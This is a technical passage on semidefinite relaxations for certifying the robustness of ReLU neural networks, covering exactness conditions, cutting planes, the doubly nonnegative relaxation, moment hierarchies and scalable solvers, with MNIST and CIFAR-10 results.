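where the second norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. This number is at least 1, and it grows as the rows of $W$ come closer to being linearly dependent. The relaxation is tight if the output at $\hat x$ is already within $\rho$ of the target, so that no change is needed. It is also tight if

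$$\rho < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W\hat x - \hat z\|_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

The conditions require that every neuron's target be positive and large compared with $\rho$, and that no neuron's weighted sum start too far from its target. They are stricter than necessary. For one neuron with weight 1, target 1 and input $-1$, they guarantee exactness only for $\rho$ below 0.25, although the relaxation is exact up to $\rho = 0.5$.

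They also exclude many layers. The matrix $WW^\top$ is invertible only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs, and $\hat z_{\min} = 0$ whenever the target has an inactive neuron.

The theorem is consistent with the two-neuron example because the example maximises a sum of outputs over a box, whereas the theorem concerns the distance to a small ball around a point.

### A second layer

Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once. The network $\max(\max(x, 0), 0)$ therefore has the same true distances as the one-layer network, but Zhang shows that its relaxation is weaker. Let $\vec z$ now be the vector for the output of the first ReLU. In the one-layer problem, $\vec z$ had to lie in the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat z\vec e$. With a second ReLU, only the vector for the final output has to lie in that ball, and $\vec z$ need only satisfy the hyperboloid condition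 that previously applied to $\vec x$.

Take target 1 and input $-1$ again. For a fixed $\vec z$ at an angle $\theta$ to $\vec e$, the closest allowed $\vec x$ is at distance

$$\|\vec z\| + \cos\theta$$

from the original input. The true solution has $\vec z = (1 - \rho)\vec e$ and $\theta = 0$, which gives $2 - \rho$. Tilting $\vec z$ slightly, so that $\cos\theta$ falls to $1 - \delta$, saves $\delta$. But $\vec z$ must become longer to stay in its allowed region, and the cost depends on the shape of that region:

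- in the ball, the extra length is about $\delta(1 - \rho)/\rho$, which is less than the saving only when $\rho > \tfrac12$;
- in the hyperboloid, it is about $\delta(1 - \rho)/(1 + \rho)$, which is always less than the saving.

So with two ReLUs, the relaxation is loose at every radius between 0 and 1. Minimising over the angle gives the bounds in the last column.

| $\rho$ | True distance | Bound with one ReLU | Bound with two ReLUs |
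|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relaxation can remain exact with a second layer. If the original input is $-a$, tilting saves only $a\delta$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the relaxation with two ReLUs is exact for $a$ up to $\tfrac13$, compared with 1 for a single ReLU.

The relaxation is also exact for a network of any depth if the output at $\hat x$ is already within $\rho$ of the target. The smallest distance is then zero, which forces every input vector onto the line through $\vec e$. Layer by layer, each spherical cap shrinks to a single point, the neuron's true output.

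Zhang's relaxation has no bounds on the hidden activations. Adding such bounds removed the whole gap in the earlier two-layer example, so a relaxation that includes them may be tighter than the table indicates.

### The experiment

Zhang tested these predictions on MNIST digits. One network had three layers of 50 neurons and took images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. A larger network took the full images and had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. Zhang truncated each network after one, two or more layers and varied $\rho$, solving 1,000 instances per setting. In each instance, $\hat x$ was a new image and the target was the network's output on the previous one. A solution counted as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than $10^3$ times the second largest.

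On the convolutional network, the success rate with one layer was 100%, except at very small and very large radii, where it dropped, partly for numerical reasons. With two or more layers, the success rate was 0%. On the smaller network, the relaxation for a single layer was most likely to fail at intermediate radii, as the theorems suggest, and became exact once $\rho$ was large enough to make the problem trivial.

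The one-layer successes go well beyond what the theorem guarantees. The small network has 49 inputs and 50 first-layer neurons, and the convolutional network has 784 input pixels and over 2,000 first-layer neurons. Because both have more first-layer neurons than inputs, $WW^\top$ has no inverse, and the theorem covers only the trivial case where the output is already close enough.

The 0% is less certain because, for the convolutional network, Zhang used a low-rank factorisation and a local solver, which can get stuck even when a rank-one solution exists. In Zhang's experience, this method succeeded consistently whenever the relaxation was tight, but this is not guaranteed. The two-ReLU calculation at least shows that we should expect failures of this kind.

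Zhang also tried the attack problem on a network with one layer of 50 neurons, using balls of increasing radius inside the half-space. Below a radius of about 0.07, the relaxation was infeasible, which proves that no input could reach the ball. The relaxation was exact between about 0.07 and 0.4, loose between 0.4 and 60, and exact again above 60. In the loose range, the input read from the first column of the matrix did not reach the ball, but the network still misclassified it.

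### Other exactness results

*Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2020) uses a Lagrangian relaxation, based on the semidefinite one, to compute an upper bound on the worst violation of a specification. It gives an algorithm for larger networks and characterises when verification is exact. Zhang describes it as parallel work on the same relaxation that measures perturbations by the largest change to any single input instead of by Euclidean distance. The pixel boxes in the margin problem also limit this largest change.

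Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, return to bounding a network's output over a fixed set of inputs. They study DeepSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that is the dual of such a relaxation. For a single neuron whose weighted sum ranges from $l$ to $u$, they prove that the relaxation is exact if the midpoint of the range is zero or positive. The earlier formula for the highest relaxed output,

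$$\tfrac12\Big(x + \sqrt{(l+u)x - lu}\Big),$$

shows that the upper bound is exact in more cases than this. If $u$ is positive, the largest value of the formula is $u$ whenever $l \ge -3u$. For a range from $-5$ to 1, however, it reaches 1.125, although the neuron's output never exceeds 1. The linear relaxation, which is tighter for a single neuron, gives exactly 1 there.

The result extends to a layer with box inputs if the weight matrix is diagonal, since each neuron then has its own input. The two-neuron example fails this condition because both neurons use both inputs.

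Azuma and colleagues also state that the relaxation of a one-layer network always has a rank-one solution when the inputs fill a ball. A single neuron contradicts this. The interval from $-2$ to 0 is a one-dimensional ball, and the neuron's output on it is always 0, but the relaxation allows an output of $\tfrac14$ at $x = -\tfrac12$. The proof moves the output vectors while holding fixed some coefficients that depend on them. (Removing neurons that are always off before lifting would avoid this particular gap, and larger second-order relaxations can be exact for one layer.)

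### Exact and useful

A negative upper bound on the margin certifies robustness, however loose the bound is. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 2 and the bound is about 2.414. If the margin were the sum of the outputs minus 2.5, the bound would be $-0.086$ and the network would be certified. With 2.3 in place of 2.5, the bound would be $+0.114$ and the network would not be certified, although the true worst case is $-0.3$. The gap prevents certification only when the true worst-case margin is negative and no further from zero than the size of the gap.

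A loose bound on distance also certifies a radius, but a smaller one. With two ReLUs and $\rho = 0.5$, the relaxation proves that no change smaller than 1.23, or 82% of the true distance, reaches the target. At $\rho = 0.8$, the certified radius is less than 40% of the true distance.

Zhang's success rates count rank-one solutions and do not measure the size of the gap when the rank is higher. The bounds can therefore be good enough to certify most images even when the success rate is 0%. Raghunathan and colleagues certified 82% of the test images on their network with three hidden layers, a depth at which Zhang's results suggest that the relaxation is rarely exact.

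If the relaxation had been exact with a unique solution, it would also have shown whether the network could be fooled on the remaining images, because whenever the bound was positive, the solution would have given an input that fools the network.

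## What constraints make the network relaxation tighter?

A cut is a constraint that holds for every run of the network but fails for some solutions of the relaxation. Adding one keeps the bound valid and can lower it. In the two-neuron example, $\max(x_1+x_2, 0) + \max(x_1-x_2, 0)$, the bound could be lower because the relaxation gives 2.414 and the true maximum is 2.

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the outputs, and let

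$$n_1 = z_1 - (x_1 + x_2), \qquad n_2 = z_2 - (x_1 - x_2)$$

be the negative parts of the two weighted sums. A negative part is 0 when the neuron is on, and otherwise it is the size of the negative sum. Both are nonnegative in every run, so $n_1n_2 \ge 0$. At the relaxed optimum, where $\vec x_1 = \vec e$ and $\vec x_2 = \vec f$, the vectors are

$$\vec n_1 = \tfrac{\sqrt2 - 1}{2}\,\vec e - \tfrac12 \vec f, \qquad \vec n_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt2 - 1}{2}\,\vec e + \tfrac12 \vec f, \qquad \vec n_1 \cdot \vec n_2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx -0.207.$$

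In the averages reading, $(n_1, n_2)$ is $(0.707, -0.293)$ or $(-0.293, 0.707)$ with equal probability. The averages of $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both positive, but the product $n_1 n_2$ is negative in both cases. The product is a linear function of the entries of $P$, so we can require it to be nonnegative, which removes this solution.

To find the new bound, combine the two ReLU equations into the identity

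$$\|\vec z_1 + \vec z_2\|^2 = 4\|\vec x_1\|^2 + \tfrac43\|\vec x_2\|^2 - 3\,\big\|\vec z_1 - \vec z_2 - \tfrac43 \vec x_2\big\|^2 - 4\,\vec n_1 \cdot \vec n_2.$$

With the cut, the last two terms cannot be positive. The input vectors have length at most 1, so $z_1 + z_2$ is at most $\sqrt{16/3} \approx 2.309$. A matrix of rank three attains this value, so the cut removes a quarter of the gap.

### Linear cuts and layer-wise matrices

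For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues therefore add the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program as one linear inequality per neuron. A feasible matrix must then satisfy the constraints of both relaxations, so the combined bound is never worse than either. For a neuron whose input ranges from $-5$ to 1, the upper bound on the output is 1 instead of 1.125. If a neuron is always off, the line forces its output to 0, and one can delete its row and column from the matrix.

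Adding the line does not improve the bound in the two-neuron example. At the relaxed optimum, each neuron's output is 1.207, which is already below the line's limit of 1.5.

Batten and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to solve the program by replacing $P$ with one smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. They can do this because the ReLU constraints only multiply values within a layer or between consecutive layers. Neighbouring matrices must have the same entries for the layer they share.

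Using these small matrices instead of the full matrix $P$ doesn't loosen the relaxation. The entries of each small matrix are the inner products of a list of vectors, and two neighbouring lists have the same inner products among the vectors for the constant and the shared layer. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so we can apply one to a whole list to make the shared vectors coincide. Joining all the lists in this way gives vectors for the whole network, and their inner products fill in the missing entries of $P$.

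For the 2018 network with 784 pixels and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, one matrix with 1,135 rows becomes three, with 985, 301 and 151 rows. The first matrix still contains every pixel, so the reduction in size is larger for deep networks with small inputs. The size of the largest matrix matters because the computation semidefinite verifiers need grows cubically, which restricts them to small models, according to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

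Making the three matrices agree takes 25,450 equations. Batten and colleagues propose a version with 300 equations, which matches the averages of the shared activations but not their products. Its bound is weaker than the full version's but never worse than the triangle relaxation's.

In their experiments, the method was about ten times faster than the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues and more accurate. On some networks it also verified more images than two methods that add linear cuts to the triangle relaxation, with running times of the same order of magnitude. One relaxes several neurons together, and the other relaxes a single neuron as a function of all its inputs. A considerable gap remained on large networks.

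### Products of linear constraints

If $z \ge 0$ and $x \le u$, then $z(u - x) \ge 0$. This inequality is redundant in the original quadratic program but not in the relaxation, where two quantities can each have a nonnegative average while their product has a negative average. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio multiply the bounds on activations by one another and by the triangle's upper line, then add the resulting inequalities to the layer-wise program.

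Lan and colleagues count about 2.29 million added inequalities from such products for a network with 784 inputs and one layer of 500 neurons, while the original relaxation had 2,284. They therefore use only products between one layer and the next, and add them in rounds. In each round, they include a larger fraction of the products for each neuron, starting with the inputs that have the largest weights, and solve the program again. They stop when the bound certifies the network or they reach the limit on rounds. They report that the share of certified cases rose from 35% to 70% on networks of about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000.

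They leave out the products $n_in_j \ge 0$, arguing that positive semidefiniteness already implies them. This is true when $i = j$, but the two-neuron example shows that it is false for different neurons. The relaxed optimum in that example satisfies every product constraint they do add, so their bound stays at 2.414.

### Nonconvex cuts and branching

Another approach goes directly to the slack $S = X - xx^\top$. The relaxation requires $S \succeq 0$, whereas in a true solution $S = 0$. The missing half is the condition

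$$w^\top X w \le (w^\top x)^2 \quad \text{for every vector } w,$$

which is not convex. Suppose we know that $t = w^\top x$ lies between $l$ and $u$. On that interval the parabola $t^2$ lies below the straight line joining its ends, so we can replace the condition by the linear cut

$$w^\top X w \le (l + u)\,t - lu.$$

The line exceeds the parabola by at most $(u - l)^2/4$, so halving the interval divides the largest error by four. The pixel bounds are cuts of this kind where $w$ selects a single pixel.

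Ma and Sojoudi build on this idea in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020). In each round, they use a linear program to find valid cuts that exclude the current relaxed optimum, and the gap goes to zero as the number of rounds increases. But each round solves the semidefinite program for the whole network again, so Lan and colleagues doubt that the method can scale. In another paper, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add a nonlinear constraint to the relaxation and handle it by solving a series of convex layer-wise programs.

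Brown and colleagues describe Ma and Sojoudi's method as equivalent to branch and bound. The overall bound is the largest of the bounds for the separate cases, and in the two-neuron example it depends heavily on the choice of split:

| Split | Bound |
|---|---|
| none | 2.414 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 2.414 |
| $x_2$ at 0 | about 2.19 |
| first neuron on or off | 2.309 |
| both neurons on or off | 2 |

Splitting $x_1$ does not tighten the bound because the relaxed optimum has $\vec x_1 = \vec e$, which remains feasible in the upper half. Splitting $x_2$ does, because the relaxed optimum gives $x_2$ a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, which is infeasible in both halves. Once both neurons are decided, the problem is linear in each of the four cases, so the bound is exact. With $k$ undecided neurons, there can be $2^k$ cases.

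Anderson and colleagues split the input range into parts. According to Brown and colleagues, Anderson's group measures how far the relaxed solution is from rank one and shows that equal parts reduce an upper bound on this measure the most. This result helps in choosing splits, but the measure is not the relaxation gap itself. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combine branching with linear constraints based on eigenvectors and prove that the method can close the gap. Branching also works with linear bounds, which take less computation than semidefinite ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives cuts for these bounds from branches that the verifier has already settled.

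### An exact convex formulation

Brown and colleagues proposed constraints that use completely positive matrices to make the convex problem exact without branching. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of outer products $vv^\top$ of vectors $v$ with nonnegative entries.

The program has a variable for the positive part and one for the negative part of every input and neuron. It also has a nonnegative slack variable for each inequality on the inputs, so that $x \le 1$ becomes $x + s = 1$. Every variable is now nonnegative, and every other constraint is an equation. The lifted program includes each linear equation $a^\top \lambda = b$ and its square, $\langle aa^\top, \Lambda\rangle = b^2$, where $\lambda$ is the vector of variables and $\Lambda$ is the matrix of their products. The ReLU equations set the entry of $\Lambda$ for each $z_i n_i$, the product of a neuron's positive and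 negative parts, to zero.

If the whole matrix, including the row and column for the constant, is completely positive, the program is exact:

1. Write the matrix as a sum of outer products of nonnegative vectors $(\xi_k, \lambda_k)$. The corner entry gives $\sum_k \xi_k^2 = 1$.
2. The two versions of each linear equation say that $a^\top\lambda$ has average $b$ and average square $b^2$. Its variance is therefore zero, so every piece satisfies the equation on its own: $a^\top\lambda_k = \xi_k b$.
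3. For each neuron, the products $z_in_i$ of the pieces add up to zero. None of them is negative, so all of them are zero, and every piece satisfies the ReLU equation.
4. If $\xi_k > 0$, then $\lambda_k/\xi_k$ is a run of the network on an allowed input. If $\xi_k = 0$, the bounded input set forces $\lambda_k = 0$.
5. The objective is an average of true values with weights $\xi_k^2$, so it cannot exceed the true maximum.

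This argument does not depend on rank. If two inputs both attain the worst case, the average of their matrices has rank two, but its objective value still equals the worst case.

Verification remains as hard as before, but all the hardness is now in the requirement that the matrix be completely positive. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that even testing whether a matrix has this property is NP-hard.

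### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The doubly nonnegative relaxation requires only these two properties. It is the first in Parrilo's sequence of semidefinite approximations to the completely positive matrices, and the later ones are larger and tighter. For matrices with up to four rows, the two properties guarantee complete positivity. Larger matrices can have both properties without being sums of nonnegative pieces, and step 3 then fails.

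This relaxation includes many cuts automatically. The negative parts and slacks are variables in their own right, so all their products are entries of the matrix and must be nonnegative. In the two-neuron example, it includes $n_1n_2 \ge 0$ and also

$$(1 + x_2)\,n_1 \ge 0, \qquad (1 - x_2)\,n_2 \ge 0.$$

The last two cuts lower the bound to $\sqrt{10} - 1 \approx 2.162$. No other entry lowers it further, because a matrix that attains this value satisfies every constraint of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. The relaxation removes about three fifths of the original gap, but it is not exact even for two neurons.

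It is also large. For 784 pixels and 500 neurons, the matrix grows from 1,285 rows to about 4,100, and more than 8 million entries must be nonnegative.

Brown and colleagues tested the full semidefinite relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. It was often exact and usually had the smallest gap of the relaxations they compared. When they no longer required the matrix entries to be nonnegative, the relative error was between 243 and 51,000. Without the squared equations for the network, it was between 63 and 40,000. Removing the unsquared input equations increased the error least, and some bounds remained exact.

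In the same experiment, the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude larger. Brown and colleagues rewrite that relaxation with a separate variable for each negative part and call the two versions equivalent, but the rewritten version is weaker. In the original, the vector for a negative part equals the difference between the vectors for the output and the weighted sum. The rewritten version requires only that the negative part's vector and this difference have the same height along $\vec e$. On the two-neuron example, the rewritten version gives a bound of 4, no better than interval arithmetic, while the original gives 2.414. If the experiment used the rewritten version, it overstates the gap of the original relaxation.

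Zhang and colleagues used a low-rank solver to test the doubly nonnegative relaxation on instances that included wider and deeper random networks, and found it exact in all but two. These networks were still small, with two inputs each, and the researchers leave open whether the relaxation is often exact for larger, trained networks.

### Higher levels of the moment hierarchy

The moment/sums-of-squares hierarchy tightens the relaxation without anyone having to choose cuts. Suppose the constraints are $g_i \ge 0$ and $h_j = 0$, and we want to prove that the objective $f$ never exceeds $\gamma$. It is enough to write

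$$\gamma - f = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i + \sum_j \tau_j\, h_j,$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials and each $\tau_j$ is any polynomial. At a feasible point the right-hand side is nonnegative, so $f \le \gamma$. Level $k$ allows terms of degree up to $2k$. At level one, the multipliers of quadratic constraints are constants, as in the dual certificates for Shor's relaxation. At level two, they can be quadratic polynomials.

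A neuron with inputs from $-1$ to 3 shows what the higher degree can do. At $x = 0$, the triangle relaxation limits its output to 0.75 and Shor's relaxation to 0.866. Let $n = z - x$ be its negative part, so that $zn = 0$. Then

$$3 - z - 3n = \big(1 - \tfrac23 z - n\big)^2 (3 - x) + 3n^2\,(x + 1) + \tfrac49 (3 - z)^2\, z + 2(1 - n)^2\, n.$$

We can check the identity by setting $n = 0$ and then $z = 0$, since one of the two always holds. Each term on the right is a square times a quantity that the constraints make nonnegative, so the left-hand side is also nonnegative. Rearranging this shows that level two on its own implies the linear cut $z \le \tfrac34(x + 1)$, which is the upper line of the triangle.

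As the level rises, the bound converges to the true maximum if the constraints bound the feasible set in a suitable algebraic form. However, the matrix grows very quickly because it needs a row for every product of up to $k$ variables. With $n$ variables, it has $n + 1$ rows at level one and $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ at level two. For 784 pixels and 500 neurons, it grows from 1,285 rows to 826,255. Storing half of the larger matrix in double precision would take about 2.7 terabytes.

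When the problem is sparse, meaning that each constraint involves only a few variables, one can keep the matrices small by forming products only within small groups of variables. For 100 separate groups of seven variables, a single level-two matrix would have 246,051 rows, while 100 separate matrices would have only 36 rows each. Azuma and colleagues cite work by Newton and Papachristodoulou that uses sparse polynomial optimisation to obtain tighter bounds for networks, including some with activation functions other than the ReLU. A fully connected layer is harder to split into small groups because every neuron uses every input.

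### Exactness at level two

A July 2026 preprint by Azuma and colleagues gives conditions under which a sparse level-two relaxation is exact. It considers a network with one hidden layer and inputs in a box, and first removes the neurons that are always on or always off. The theorem then requires the following:

- Each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other undecided neuron.
- If two neurons share inputs, the shared inputs affect both through a single weighted sum, apart from a constant factor for each neuron.
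- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron in such a pair has enough freedom in its private inputs to be on or off.
- For each pair, any direct dependence of the objective on the inputs goes through the same weighted sums that feed the two neurons. Such dependence arises when neurons that are always on pass their inputs straight to the output.

The proof uses the fact that the two neurons in a pair are independent once the shared sum is fixed. At either end of the shared sum's range, the convex hull for each neuron is a triangle. Azuma and colleagues show that these triangles determine the convex hull for the pair. Every linear bound on the pair then splits into bounds on single neurons, and adding up their certificates proves the bound on the pair. Their worked example has four inputs and three undecided neurons. The true maximum is 6.5, and Mosek found a level-two certificate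 for the pair with an error of about $10^{-8}$.

The preprint takes exactness for a single neuron from an earlier paper by the same authors and applies it to any box and any linear objective. At level one this exactness fails, as the limits of 0.866 and 0.75 show. The identity above proves one case at level two, but the theorem requires the general case, with both shared and private inputs, which the preprint does not prove separately.

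The theorem does not cover the two-neuron example, because its neurons share both inputs through two different sums, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and have no private inputs. An ordinary fully connected network violates the first condition once three neurons are undecided. Azuma and colleagues list as open problems both pairs that share more than one sum and networks in which a neuron shares inputs with several others.

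## How are the programs solved for larger networks?

Most ways of tightening the relaxation also enlarge it, and even the basic program soon becomes too large for a standard solver. The matrix $P$ has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each neuron, so doubling the size of the network roughly quadruples the number of entries. With 10,000 inputs and neurons in total, $P$ has about 50 million free entries. They take up 400 megabytes in double precision, which an ordinary laptop can store.

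The linear algebra inside an interior-point method needs far more. Each iteration factorises matrices of the size of $P$, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. It also solves a system of linear equations with one row per constraint. With $m$ constraints, this system has $m^2$ coefficients and takes on the order of $m^3$ operations to solve. In the worst case, $m$ is comparable to the number of entries in $P$. For $n$ neurons, memory then grows like $n^4$ and time like $n^6$, the rates that Dathathri and colleagues give. At 10,000 neurons the system would have 50 million rows. It is symmetric, so half of it is enough, and that half takes

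$$\tfrac12 \times (5 \times 10^7)^2 \times 8 \text{ bytes} = 10^{16} \text{ bytes},$$

or 10 petabytes. The basic relaxation has only about four constraints per neuron, so a solver that takes advantage of this would need about 40,000 rows and 6.4 gigabytes. But the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which has a constraint for every matrix entry, does reach the worst case. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, put the practical limit much lower. They describe a matrix with just under 1,000 rows, enough for MNIST images and 200 hidden neurons, as already close to what solvers such as Mosek can handle.

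### First-order methods on the dual

A certificate consists only of multipliers, so a solver can work without ever forming $P$. Dathathri and colleagues search for good multipliers with the same kind of gradient steps that train a network. They first rescale every activation to lie between $-1$ and $1$. For multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian of the network's quadratic program is then

$$c(\lambda) + g(\lambda)^\top x + \tfrac12 x^\top H(\lambda)\, x = c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 v^\top M v, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g(\lambda)^\top \\ g(\lambda) & H(\lambda) \end{pmatrix},$$

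where $v = (1, x)$ holds the constant and all the activations. Choose a further multiplier $\kappa_i \ge 0$ for each constraint $v_i^2 \le 1$. Let $-\delta$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\operatorname{Diag}(\kappa) - M$, or set $\delta = 0$ if no eigenvalue is negative. Then

$$v^\top M v = \sum_i \kappa_i v_i^2 - v^\top\big(\operatorname{Diag}(\kappa) - M\big)v \;\le\; \sum_i (\kappa_i + \delta)\,v_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i (\kappa_i + \delta),$$

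so the worst-case margin is at most

$$f(\lambda, \kappa) = c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 \sum_i (\kappa_i + \delta).$$

The term $\delta$ is the eigenvalue repair described earlier, so the multipliers only have to be nonnegative. The function $f$ is convex, and its minimum equals the optimal value of the 2018 relaxation with the same activation bounds.

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Find a unit eigenvector $w$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $\operatorname{Diag}(\kappa) - M$.
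2. Compute the gradient of $f$ while treating $w$ as fixed. This works because the smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of $w^\top(\operatorname{Diag}(\kappa) - M)w$ over all unit vectors. (If several eigenvectors attain the minimum, any of them gives a usable direction, called a subgradient.)
3. Move the multipliers against the gradient, and replace any negative ones by zero.

The first step uses the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network, and the software that computes gradients during training can compute it. The solver therefore never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations.

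Dathathri and colleagues start at $\lambda = 0$. With the best $\kappa$, this gives the bound that follows from the ranges of the last hidden layer alone. Every later iterate also gives a valid bound if $\delta$ is correct. The Lanczos algorithm approximates the smallest eigenvalue from above, so it can make $\delta$ too small and the bound too low. For the final bound, they therefore compute all the eigenvalues with a standard method. This takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for an iteration with Lanczos. It also requires storing the whole matrix, which takes only 3.2 gigabytes for 20,000 activations.

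The solver was tested in 2020 on networks trained without regard to verification. The fully connected networks had about 1,000 activations. One convolutional design had about 10,000 activations and 200,000 weights, and the other had about 20,000 activations and 2 million weights. The test images came from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 in the MNIST images and by up to 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly under attack, and the share for which each relaxation proved robustness.

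| Network | Correct under attack | Semidefinite | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, 10,000 activations | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 activations | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 activations | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The fully connected network in the first row is the adversarially trained one from the 2018 experiment, in which Mosek certified 82% of the images. The rise to 91% came from a tighter relaxation, which Dathathri and colleagues obtained by computing the activation ranges with bound propagation instead of interval arithmetic. Better optimisation does not explain the rise, since the first-order bounds were slightly worse than Mosek's on a small sample of identical programs.

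On one graphics processor, the solver ran for up to 15 minutes per problem for the fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones. For the largest network in the table, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 31 percentage points, and in preliminary experiments the gap widened with network size. Interior-point methods cannot solve programs this large to provide a comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the relaxation and how much from stopping the solver early.

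### Low-rank factorisation

A second approach, the Burer–Monteiro factorisation, compresses $P$ by writing it as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has one row per variable and only $r$ columns. The solver then optimises over $U$. Every matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't have to enforce that constraint separately. With 10,000 rows and $r = 10$, $U$ has 100,000 entries, compared with about 50 million distinct entries in $P$. In the vector reading, each activation gets a vector with $r$ coordinates.

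The rank-constrained problem is not convex, because the average of two matrices of rank $r$ can have a higher rank. At $r = 1$ it is the original NP-hard problem. A general-purpose solver will find a local maximum, but the value of that matrix, like that of any feasible matrix, doesn't prove an upper bound.

Along with a local maximum $U$, the solver returns multipliers $y$ that can prove this solution is optimal for the full semidefinite relaxation. The multipliers make the gradient of the Lagrangian zero, and they are zero for every constraint that isn't tight. In the notation used for dual certificates, the zero gradient means $ZU = 0$, and the two properties together imply that $b^\top y$ equals the objective value at $U$. If $Z \succeq 0$ as well, weak duality implies that no feasible matrix of any rank has a higher value.

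The earlier problem of maximising $x^2 + x$ subject to $x^2 \le 1$ shows both outcomes. At $r = 1$, a solver can stop at the local maximum $x = -1$, where the value is 0. The multipliers there give

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the eigenvalue $-1$, so there is no certificate. Now allow a second column. The variable becomes a vector in the plane, $\vec x = (-\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the objective $\|\vec x\|^2 + \vec e \cdot \vec x$ becomes $1 - \cos\theta$. The old solution is at $\theta = 0$, which is no longer a local maximum, and the objective rises all the way to 2 at $\theta = \pi$. That point is $x = 1$, the true maximum, where $Z$ has eigenvalues 0 and 1 and certifies the solution.

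Chiu and Zhang turn this into an algorithm for networks:

1. Find a local solution with $r$ columns, starting from $r = 2$ or more, and keep its multipliers.
2. Set any negative multipliers on inequalities to zero and compute the smallest eigenvalue of $Z$.
3. If it is nonnegative or only slightly negative, return the repaired bound.
4. Otherwise, add a column to $U$, use the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue to leave the old solution, and return to the first step.

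The third step assumes that the solver has found the right multipliers. Chiu and Zhang prove that only one set of multipliers satisfies the first-order conditions, as long as no neuron's input is exactly at the corner of the ReLU. Under that condition, if $U$ is globally optimal and has enough columns for the relaxation's solutions, its multipliers must form a certificate.

In the reported experiments, ten columns were always enough to bring the gap between $U$'s objective value and the bound down to about $10^{-8}$. A guarantee requires the number of columns, $r$, to grow like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of rows, and there are counterexamples just below that threshold. With 10,000 rows, $\sqrt n$ is 100, so $U$ would have on the order of a million entries. The dual problem is the same for every $r$, so no certificate from it can give a tighter bound than the semidefinite optimum.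 A global solution at rank $r$ could give a tighter bound, because limiting the rank can only lower the optimum.

In 2020, Zhang used two columns for the exactness experiments on a convolutional network, and each problem took 15 to 60 minutes. The solver did not need the eigenvalue test when the second column came out as zero. Under suitable regularity conditions, a local solution with a zero column is global, because if $Z$ had a negative eigenvalue, filling that column could improve the objective.

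Chiu and Zhang tested their algorithm on three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The adversary could move the image anywhere within a Euclidean ball. For two of the networks, the table shows how many of 1,000 images survived an attack and how many each method certified. "Neuron bounds" are ranges for the hidden neurons, which Chiu and Zhang computed with linear programs. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2021 and 2022, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. In this test it had 300 seconds per problem.

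| Training and radius | Survived attack | Low-rank, neuron bounds | Low-rank, no neuron bounds | α,β-CROWN | Best linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 248 | 11 |
| Ordinary, 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 797 | 728 |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 124 | 37 |

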